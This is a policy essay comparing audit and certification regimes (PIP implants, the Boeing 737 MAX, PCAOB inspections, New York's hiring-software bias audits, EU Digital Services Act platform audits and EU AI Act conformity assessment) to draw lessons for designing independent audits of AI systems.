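Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone in place of the medical gel it had declared. Around 300,000 women received its implants. Under EU law, PIP needed a notified body, an organisation designated by a member state, to approve its quality system, and it could choose which one to hire. It hired TÜV Rheinland of Germany. (The EU also gives notified bodies a role in checking some high-risk AI systems.)

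TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. According to a 2017 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland announced every visit in advance and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. The purchasing records could have shown whether PIP was buying enough medical gel to fill its implants. PIP's founder later told police that staff had hidden the evidence before inspections. The French regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures.

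The audits of PIP lacked an unannounced check of the product itself, like the colleges' repeat readings in Gujarat. Letting PIP choose its auditor may have made matters worse, but random assignment by itself would probably not have exposed the fraud, because any auditor who gave notice and examined only the paperwork would have been easy to fool. The Court of Justice held that the law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test implants or read business records, though they had to act on evidence of a problem. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU law now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers like PIP unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples.

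### The 737 MAX: the checkers worked for Boeing

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking of new aircraft designs, because it has too few engineers to do it all. The FAA used to appoint these employees, and they reported to it. From 2009, Boeing, which already paid the employees who acted for the FAA, also selected and managed them. In ISO's terms this is first-party work, although it carries a government's authority.

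Some of that work concerned the 737 MAX and its flight-control software, MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of such employees said they perceived undue pressure.

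The missing safeguard here was independence, because the people with the relevant knowledge depended on Boeing for their jobs. The FAA relied on them to tell it what mattered. They saw far more than TÜV Rheinland, which was formally independent but saw too little, but they had reasons to keep quiet. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each appointment and forbidding managers to interfere with the work, although Boeing still pays the employees.

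### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

American companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. Congress left that arrangement in place after Enron collapsed, but in 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. The PCAOB is the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI. Before 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another, much as nuclear operators do. Critics summed up those reviews as "You scratch my back, I will scratch yours", though they ended in an overall opinion of the firm, which the PCAOB's reports don't give.

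According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), the PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year, in practice six firms. It inspects other auditors of listed companies at least once every three years. Inspectors pick a sample of a firm's audits and examine parts of each. The latest sample was 64 audits at each of the Big Four, the four largest firms. The most serious type of finding is that the firm signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it.

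The firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it with the PCAOB. It can then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator that oversees the PCAOB, to review the findings. The law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on every inspection. The published part describes failures in individual audits but replaces the clients' names with "Issuer A", "Issuer B" and so on.

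Criticism of the firm's quality controls goes in a separate part, which is private at first. An example would be a finding that partners rarely review their staff's work, a problem that affects every client. The board publishes the criticism only if the firm fails to address it to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. In a late 2020 statement, a PCAOB board member called this a carrot and a stick, and stressed that the law encourages firms to fix such problems but does not compel them to.

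If the PCAOB issues its report on 1 March 2027, the firm has until 1 March 2028 to send evidence of what it has changed. Inspectors assess the evidence and tell the firm what they will recommend, the firm can respond, and the board votes. If the board votes against the firm, the criticism becomes public unless the SEC overturns the decision, as the PCAOB explains in its guidance.

By the deadline, the firm must have made "substantial, good-faith progress" on the problem but doesn't have to have solved it, according to PCAOB's *Discussion Draft Staff Guidelines for Developing a Satisfactory Remediation Plan*. Staff consider whether the firm has made a meaningful change that addresses the criticism, is well designed, has been put into practice, and works or can be expected to work. For a long-term fix, a plan with milestones can be enough. Repeating a training course that failed last time counts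 against the firm. IOSA is stricter, because an airline can't join the registry while a finding is open.

An auditor can choose to tell clients about the PCAOB's private criticisms of its work. The PCAOB has said that neither the law nor its rules stop a firm from discussing them with a client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit. A large client can insist on an answer, as an airline's code-share partner can, but small shareholders can't.

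### Does the 12-month rule work?

The rule is still in force. The PCAOB cited it in its May 2026 report on KPMG, and in September it published withheld parts of two earlier reports because problems had not been dealt with in time. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Report JAMS LLP*, a mock-up about an invented firm, illustrates a new report format that staff are discussing. The format would keep new criticisms private but repeat any that the board had published in the previous three years.

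The PCAOB is also easing the standard for audit firms' quality controls. In 2024 it adopted rules that would have required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their controls. It later proposed dropping that requirement, according to *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Law360). *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the board had voted in September to ease the standard. The SEC gave final approval on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026).

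There is little evidence on whether the rule makes firms improve. The private criticisms do seem to be related to audit quality. Aobdia, in *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms’ Quality Control System Deficiencies*, used PCAOB data on firm-wide deficiencies and found that firms with more of them tended to do worse audits. The threat of publication also seems to matter to small firms. Udeh (2017), in *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports*, studied 158 published sets of criticisms and found that the number of deficiencies disclosed affected whether small firms gave up their registration. Investors may benefit when a weak firm leaves the market, but that doesn't show that the rule makes firms improve.

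Delay weakens the threat of public criticism. *No news is bad news*, a study of the largest audit firms from 2007 to 2015, notes that criticisms were published one to four years later than expected. The PCAOB did not publish its criticisms of Deloitte's 2007 controls until 2011, when the firm could say they were out of date.

The rule creates the biggest gap in the evidence. When a firm satisfies the board, outsiders see neither the criticism nor the fix, so they can't judge whether the board was too easily satisfied. To address this without exposing individual firms, the board member's 2020 statement proposed an annual report on how many firms had each type of problem, how many fixed it, and what worked.

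Inspectors publicly reported serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in both 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. According to calculations in the article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, chance is very unlikely to explain the latest drop, and earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%.

The firms may have improved that much. But the SEC had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. In 2025 the House of Representatives had also passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, although the Senate removed that part. A law firm told auditors there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings. The four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier they had all had the same date, and the article suggests that the board removed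 findings after firms objected, though it describes this as speculation. The rate could also have fallen because inspectors picked different audits. Challenges to draft findings are confidential, so investors can't tell whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient.

### Accrediting and paying AI auditors

Most current proposals for AI begin with accreditation. Brundage and colleagues want a programme with several tiers of certification, extra endorsements for specialties, and real consequences for bad work. The UK government's plan of September 2025 would start by developing a code of ethics and a skills framework, as steps towards certifying individual AI assurance professionals. Accreditation should keep out incompetent auditors, but it did not prevent dishonesty in Gujarat, where all the auditors were certified and many still made up their readings.

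Brundage and colleagues also propose rules on independence, which Illinois has begun to write into law. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor. They are less definite about payment, saying that alternatives to the auditee-pays model, in which a company chooses and pays its own auditor, urgently need to be explored.

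The Gujarat design is the obvious candidate for AI audits. Developers would pay into a common pool, and an oversight body would assign the auditors and set their fees. IATA does something similar for airlines. It picks the audit team and collects the fee, but it answers to the airlines it audits.

Some of the design would work poorly for AI audits. Gujarat had hundreds of fairly similar factories and dozens of audit firms, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and each works differently. A new auditor might need months to understand one of them. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem in financial auditing and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year. They also thought auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but noted that in the United States, concern for reputation hasn't been enough without a regulator.

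Measurements are also harder to repeat in an AI audit. A second team can rerun an automated test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks if the developer has kept the same version of the model and its settings, but a team that repeats an interview about whether managers listen to safety staff might get different answers. Accuracy bonuses would therefore suit model evaluations much better than judgements about the company, and auditors who earned bonuses only for work that someone could recheck might neglect the rest.

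A more basic objection is that there are too few qualified people without ties to the companies. Much of the expertise in testing the most capable models comes from working at the companies that build them, or from evaluation groups that depend on those companies for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* is an example. Brundage, who co-wrote it, used to work at OpenAI, and several of his co-authors belong to organisations that already test AI models and could apply for the accreditation the paper proposes. Waiting periods would shrink the supply further. Even in accounting, a far larger and older profession, former Big Four staff work at the PCAOB and the SEC, and the article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that Congress ask whether they stayed out of decisions about their old firms.

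Brundage and colleagues would let audit firms subcontract or form consortia when no single firm has all the skills needed. That helps with gaps in expertise but not with conflicts of interest, because one conflicted member can still soften a joint conclusion. An AI scheme could make better use of scarce independent experts by following the example of Gujarat, where private auditors, including firms that were filing false reports elsewhere, kept doing the audits while the colleges rechecked only a fifth of the readings. Experts with disclosed ties could do much of the testing, and those without ties could be reserved for choosing the auditors and repeating a random sample of their work.

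## Audits of hiring software in New York and of large online platforms in the EU

Two laws already require companies to have their algorithms audited every year and to publish the results. New York City's law covers software that screens job candidates, and the EU's covers the largest online platforms. Under both laws, the company chooses and pays its auditor, as the Gujarat factories did before the trial, but outsiders can read at least part of the findings.

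### New York's bias audit

Since July 2023, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has barred employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the software vendor or have a financial stake in either.

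The main number in the audit is the **impact ratio**. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool selects, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply, and the tool selects 60 of the women and 80 of the men for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups. Combinations such as Black women get their own ratios, because a tool can select women overall and Black applicants overall at reasonable rates and still select few Black women.

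Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.75, or 0.2, complies once it publishes the number, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The impact ratio can also leave out large differences among the top scorers. When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, then 4% of the women and 16% of the men get an interview, a ratio of 0.25.

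Missing data can also distort the ratios. Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios and reports only how many there were. If a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, the ratio is 0.9. But if it also rejected 100 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the true rate for women would be 180 ÷ 500 = 36% and the ratio would be 0.72. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed the 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first 16 months and concluded that missing data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule.

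### Who decides whether the law applies

In October and November 2023, 155 students looked for the audits on the websites of 391 employers, searching as a job seeker might and spending up to half an hour on each site. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, according to *Null Compliance* (2024).

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, experience 30% and an interview 30% therefore needs an audit. If it changed the weights to 35%, 30% and 35%, it wouldn't need one, even with the same software and applicants.

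Each employer makes this judgement about itself, and outsiders can't see the weights. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might use one the law doesn't cover, or might be breaking the law. *Null Compliance* calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate what share of covered employers comply. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One firm said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

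Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that mark. Several auditors had clients who paid for a legally required audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8.

The incentives explain this fairly well. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer with a bad ratio may well decide that risking the fine is safer than publishing evidence that could be used to sue it. I think this is a serious problem for any law that requires publication but lets companies decide whether they are covered, because the companies with the worst results have the most reason to decide that they aren't.

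New York City doesn't collect the audits of hiring software. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them and found that some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Checking whether a tool has improved requires both audits.

### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time told the city council that the department had received few complaints. She also said that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed.

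In December 2025, after a review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the department.

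The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers comply. Candidates can't easily complain about a tool they don't know about, and complaints made by phone will probably get lost. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to take the matter up with the employer.

Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy works on these audits, also explain that researchers had already identified the 32 companies as having published audits. The 17 potential violations were therefore all among employers that had at least tried to comply in public, and the comparison does not cover the much larger number that had posted no audit.

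The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools, which could reveal how much a score affects hiring decisions. But it declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, so it will seldom use those methods unless someone complains.

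This may change under Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission and took over the department in early 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's advice to clients, he has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

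### How the EU audits large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act makes clear which companies must be audited, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates by name each platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most of the second round of audit reports came out in late 2025. Because the list of companies was public, Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) could name the two whose reports were missing, Temu and XNXX.

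Article 37 of the Act requires a yearly audit at the platform's expense. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the 12 months after. The fee can't depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor needs proven technical expertise. The platform must give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data, including data about its algorithms, and answer the auditor's questions.

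The audit covers dozens of duties, including several on recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos each user sees. A platform has to explain the main factors its recommender uses and offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. It also has to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" its service creates, for example to elections or to children's health.

For each duty, the auditor gives one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative. If an opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a deadline, a requirement whose wording *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces. The platform then has one month to adopt a formal reply, called an audit implementation report. It can reject a recommendation, but must justify doing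 so and describe any other steps it has taken to comply.

### Two versions of each report

Under Article 42, the platform sends the full audit report to the Commission and to the regulator in the EU country where it is based. Within three months of receiving the report, the platform must also publish it, together with its risk assessment and its reply to the auditor. It can remove material from the public version if publication might reveal confidential information, make the service easier to attack, undermine public security or harm users.

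The platform makes these cuts itself, but regulators get the uncut report and the platform's reasons for each removal, so they can catch a platform that abuses the rule to hide embarrassing findings. An airline under IOSA, by contrast, can keep its whole report from a regulator unless national law requires disclosure.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the platforms remove from the audit documents they publish. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists Pinterest's first report under a file name that includes "with-Redactions", and Google (2025) marks its reply to its auditor as a "Non-Confidential Version". Readers cannot tell from either label whether the missing passages describe a security weakness or a failed test. The platforms could publish the number of cuts and the legal ground for each at little risk, which would give readers some idea of what is missing.

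Much of what a reader would want to know is missing even from the full versions of these reports, because the auditors didn't examine it. That is probably a bigger reason than redaction why the public learns so little from them.

### What the auditors found

Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, published in late 2024. Every platform except Wikipedia received a negative overall opinion. In the second round, only Snapchat and the pornography site Stripchat avoided a negative opinion, according to KPMG's own magazine, Compact. One failure is enough for a negative overall opinion, so the opinion doesn't distinguish a platform that missed a minor deadline from one that ignored its main duties.

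The auditors were much more lenient on systemic risk. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X was the only platform to get a negative opinion on any of its systemic-risk duties in the first round. Most auditors checked whether the platform had a documented process for assessing risks, but not whether it had found the right ones.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reviews most of the first reports and finds that EY let the companies it audited interpret the law. The Act says that platforms must suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content. Facebook's management defined this as starting at seven violations in a year, which leads to a 24-hour block in the country concerned, and EY audited Facebook against definitions like that one. Such an audit can show whether Facebook follows its own policy, but not whether the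 policy is lawful. Still, the public probably would not have learned about the seven-violation threshold without the report, and people who think it too lenient can now challenge it.

The audits of recommender systems were particularly thin. EY inspected YouTube's code and documentation and confirmed that the main factors in the recommender matched what YouTube tells its users. This check is useful, but a recommender that matches its description can still steer teenagers towards videos about extreme dieting. EY declined to give an opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms, saying that algorithms may not work as intended, which Holznagel reasonably argues is a reason to test them.

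He gives another example from Facebook and Instagram. Both offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, but campaigners complained that the apps don't keep this setting after a user chooses it. EY's audit didn't treat this as a problem, though a tester with a phone could have noticed it in a day.

Auditors also skipped many duties. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok, because the Commission was already investigating the platforms. The European Contact Group, a coalition of large accounting firms, had recommended this in many such cases, arguing that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

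I don't find the argument about evidence convincing. Auditors never see all the evidence, and the Act requires only "a reasonable level of assurance" (*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024). An auditor could give a conclusion and state what it was based on. The Act requires auditors who can't reach an opinion to explain why, but it doesn't list an open investigation as an excuse. A second opinion would also be most useful on the duties under investigation.

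### X changes its auditor

X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting for its first audit. The Commission had opened an investigation into X in December 2023, including into its handling of systemic risks. Despite the investigation, FTI gave conclusions on X's duties to handle those risks, and two were negative.

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks on its service. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but never gave FTI the document. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people, which it counted only as a way to reduce risk. FTI thought the policy might also create risks, since the posts stay online, and that X should have assessed both effects. FTI couldn't verify that the supporting documents for X's risk assessments existed, so it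 reached no conclusion on whether X had kept them.

In its formal reply, X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the law was still unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's advice and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

FTI's harsh findings could mean that X was worse than other platforms, that FTI was stricter than other auditors, or both. The second audit helps a little in separating these explanations because it covered the same company. The negative opinions on systemic risk disappeared, though no auditor found that X had fixed the problems. A company that can choose its auditor can get this result without anyone acting dishonestly, by hiring a firm whose published policy is to stay silent.

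Publication let outsiders see that X had switched auditors, though it didn't prevent the switch. Albert could compare the two reports, read X's reasons for rejecting the recommendations, and note that AliExpress was the only other platform to change auditors. If an American nuclear plant had rejected INPO's advice in the same way, the public would probably never have known. The regulators still have FTI's full report and can use it for leads, even on matters BDO chose to leave out.

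When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties but had not reached a decision on systemic risk.

### What vetted researchers can see

*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) would not class any of these as third-party audits, because it reserves the term for examiners who have no contract with the company, such as academics and journalists. It classes hired firms as second parties. ISO's definition requires independence but would allow a contract. X's change of auditor shows why the paper distinguishes between examiners with and without a contract.

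Article 40 of the Act lets some of these outsiders obtain data that a platform doesn't publish. A researcher applies to a national regulator for the data. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can keep the data secure, and promise to publish her results free of charge. The data must be necessary for a study of systemic risks in the EU or of the measures against them. If the regulator approves, it makes her a "vetted researcher" and orders the platform to provide the data.

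The platform then has 15 days to object, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would endanger security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. The detailed rules for these requests took effect only in October 2025. Under a separate, simpler procedure, platforms must let qualifying researchers, including some at non-profits, study data that is already public. The fine against X was partly for obstructing this access.

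The Act gives vetted researchers access to platform data but no right to the unredacted audit, so they are not vetted parties in the sense used for audit reports. A vetted researcher studying whether a video platform steers teenagers towards extreme dieting, for example, could request records of what the platform recommended to teenage accounts and count the dieting videos. Someone reading the platform's audit may learn instead that the company has a procedure for assessing risks to children and that the auditor thought it adequate.

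A researcher can choose her own question, and the platform can't replace her if it dislikes the answer. But she examines one risk at a time, whereas an auditor has to review all the platform's duties every year. Her work can also expose a weak audit. If she found that a quarter of the videos recommended to certain teenagers promoted extreme dieting, a positive opinion on the platform's risk assessment would look hard to defend.

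Hartmann and colleagues want journalists and campaign groups to have similar access. They also criticise the EU AI Act for giving researchers no comparable right to data about high-risk AI systems.

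## The EU AI Act: conformity assessment and confidential files

The EU's AI Act makes less information public than the Digital Services Act does. Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, a company will have to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. Most companies will assess their own systems, and they won't have to publish their test results. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems.

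### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. First, it can be a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a toy or medical device, or a safety component of such a product. This applies only if that type of product needs outside assessment before sale. Second, it can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. *Annex III*, an online copy of the list at artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains 25 uses in eight areas, including education, hiring, policing and the courts.

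A provider, roughly the company that develops and sells the system, can claim an exemption if a listed system poses no significant risk. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The public entry includes the exemption claimed but not the reasoning, which authorities can request. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, the European Commission interprets the exemptions narrowly in its draft guidelines.

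This is an improvement on New York, where an employer that decides the bias-audit law doesn't apply to it leaves no public record. But a provider that believes its system isn't on the list still doesn't have to register it.

### Who assesses a CV screener and a face-recognition system

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. Filtering applications is on the list, and the software also profiles people because it processes personal data to predict how well they would work. Under Article 6 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Giving the software's score less weight in hiring decisions can take an employer outside New York's law, but the software would still be high-risk in the EU.

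The company that develops the software also assesses it. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps. The company checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that it developed the software as the documentation describes. In ISO's terms, this is first-party assessment. No outsider has to look at the software before employers start using it.

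The other route is assessment by a notified body, the type of organisation that approved PIP's quality system. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an annotated copy of the provision, limits this route to biometrics, one of the eight listed areas. For example, a broadcaster might buy software that searches its archive for the faces of public figures, which the Commission's *Biometrics* describes as remote biometric identification.

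Whether the archive software needs a notified body depends on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance:

- If the standards exist and the provider has applied them in full, it can choose either route.
- If they don't exist, or the provider has applied only some of them, it must use a notified body. (The Commission can write "common specifications" to fill gaps in the standards.)
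- If the EU has accepted a standard with a restriction, the notified body assesses the restricted part.

Of the 25 listed uses, only the three biometric ones can require an outside assessor. For the other 22, which include helping a judge apply the law and deciding who loses a welfare benefit, the provider assesses its own system. Software that identifies politicians in old news footage is a biometric use and may need a certificate, though it may not once the standards are complete.

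The provider can choose any notified body, as PIP did, with two exceptions. First, if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a public authority that enforces the Act does the notified body's job. The Omnibus added the second exception, which covers certain systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for it and assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, though the provider still pays.

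This feature resembles the Gujarat trial, in which factories no longer chose their own auditors, and it is probably the best part of the Act's system of outside assessment. It will apply to very few systems, because AI in regulated products is excluded and most listed uses don't need an outside assessor.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment by either route. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This suits software that updates often, but it makes the first assessment more important, since the assessor has to judge versions that don't exist yet.

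### AI inside a medical device

By contrast, EU medical device law already requires a notified body to assess diagnostic software such as the company's hypothetical X-ray product. The AI Act adds its own requirements to that assessment instead of creating a second one. The same body can therefore check both sets of requirements, if the authorities have confirmed its independence and its competence in AI. The Omnibus also added a review of the company's quality management system, followed by periodic audits, to this procedure.

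Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, instead of using an outside assessor, if it follows harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that the manufacturer keeps this option when the product includes high-risk AI. To use it for such a product, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

The Omnibus removed industrial machinery from this system. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. It also has until August 2027 to identify other products for which some of the AI Act's requirements can be limited because existing safety law protects people well enough.

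### What the notified body sees and whom it tells

The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives a notified body access to a provider's information in stages. The body starts with the technical documentation and the description of the quality management system. It can get full access to the training and test data where it needs them. It can ask for more tests, and must run its own if the provider's don't satisfy it. It gets access to the model itself, including the parameters, only after a reasoned request and only when every other reasonable means of checking conformity has failed.

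That order protects trade secrets, but it could make problems harder to find. An assessor who has seen only documents and data must justify a request to examine the model, and she may not yet know what to look for in it.

After approval, the notified body audits the provider periodically and can visit its premises. Annex VII doesn't mention unannounced visits, which EU device law introduced after PIP. The X-ray company will therefore get unannounced visits under device law, but the maker of the archive software may not.

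The notified body sends its reasoned decisions and audit reports to the provider. *Article 45*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out what it must tell others. It must inform the national authority that oversees notified bodies of every certificate it issues, refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws, and the authority can ask about the notified body's other assessment work. The notified body must tell other notified bodies about refusals and withdrawals without being asked, and about approvals if they ask. Bodies that assess similar systems also share relevant information about the problems behind negative results.

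The Act makes it harder for a provider to shop for a lenient assessor. A provider must declare that it hasn't applied to two notified bodies at once, and if one body refuses a certificate, the next one it applies to will know. But Article 45 doesn't mention applications that a provider withdraws before a decision. A provider that expects to fail could therefore withdraw and try another body, which might not hear about the first attempt.

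Neither Annex VII nor Article 45 gives the hospital that buys the X-ray software a right to the notified body's report. A large hospital group could perhaps insist on seeing it before signing a contract, as airlines do with IOSA reports, but a small clinic probably couldn't.

### The confidentiality rules

*Article 78*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires everyone who applies the Act, including the Commission and notified bodies, to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and the effectiveness of inspections and audits. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These duties don't stop them from exchanging information or issuing warnings.

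Oxford Law Blogs (2025) defends confidential disclosure to authorities because it protects trade secrets while allowing meaningful oversight, and notes that European courts already use similar procedures in competition cases. The argument is sound if the authority reads what it receives. But under the self-assessment route, the CV company keeps its file and sends it to an authority only on request.

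Other public bodies can also request the documentation. If a national equality body suspects that the CV software rejects older applicants, under the Omnibus it can obtain the documentation through the authority that enforces the AI Act, provided it needs the documents for its work. An applicant with the same suspicion has no such right.

When a police or immigration authority develops its own high-risk system, stricter rules keep the technical documentation on its premises. The supervising authority can see the file or get a copy immediately on request, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it. Sharing is restricted but guaranteed, unlike under IOSA, where an airline can usually refuse a regulator access.

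### What the database leaves out

Providers of most Annex III systems must register them in the EU database before sale. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* specifies that the public entry for the CV software will include its purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, the instructions for use and the company's declaration that it complies. The entry won't include test results, so it won't give EU job applicants the impact ratios that applicants in New York can read if the employer has posted them. The database does let researchers count the registered systems, which nobody can do in New York.

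Systems for policing, migration and border control are registered in a non-public section of the EU database. *Article 49* limits access to the European Commission and the national authorities that supervise those systems. Safety systems in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are registered nationally instead.

| | CV screener | Face search for a broadcaster | Face search for police |
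|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessor | None | Notified body, avoidable if the provider fully applies standards | Public authority, avoidable in the same way |
| Database entry | Public | Public | Restricted |
| Operating logic in the entry | Yes | Yes | No |
| Certificate details in the entry | Not applicable | Yes, if there is a certificate | No |

Secrecy doesn't explain the last two rows. It is a good reason to keep the public out of the police section, but the entries omit the operating logic and the certificate even though only authorities can read that section. The national authority that assessed a system will have its own records, but an authority in another country can't learn from the database whether anyone independent checked the system. The restricted entries also omit the summary of how a system might affect people's rights, which public bodies must provide when they use other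 listed systems.

*Automating authority*, a report by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, criticises the EU for building the infrastructure for security AI "away from the public eye". The police have a reasonable case for hiding where a camera is or what sets off an alert, but it is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that a force had assessed its software's effect on people's rights.

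### Later deadlines, missing standards and few assessors

The requirements for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as the X-ray software, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

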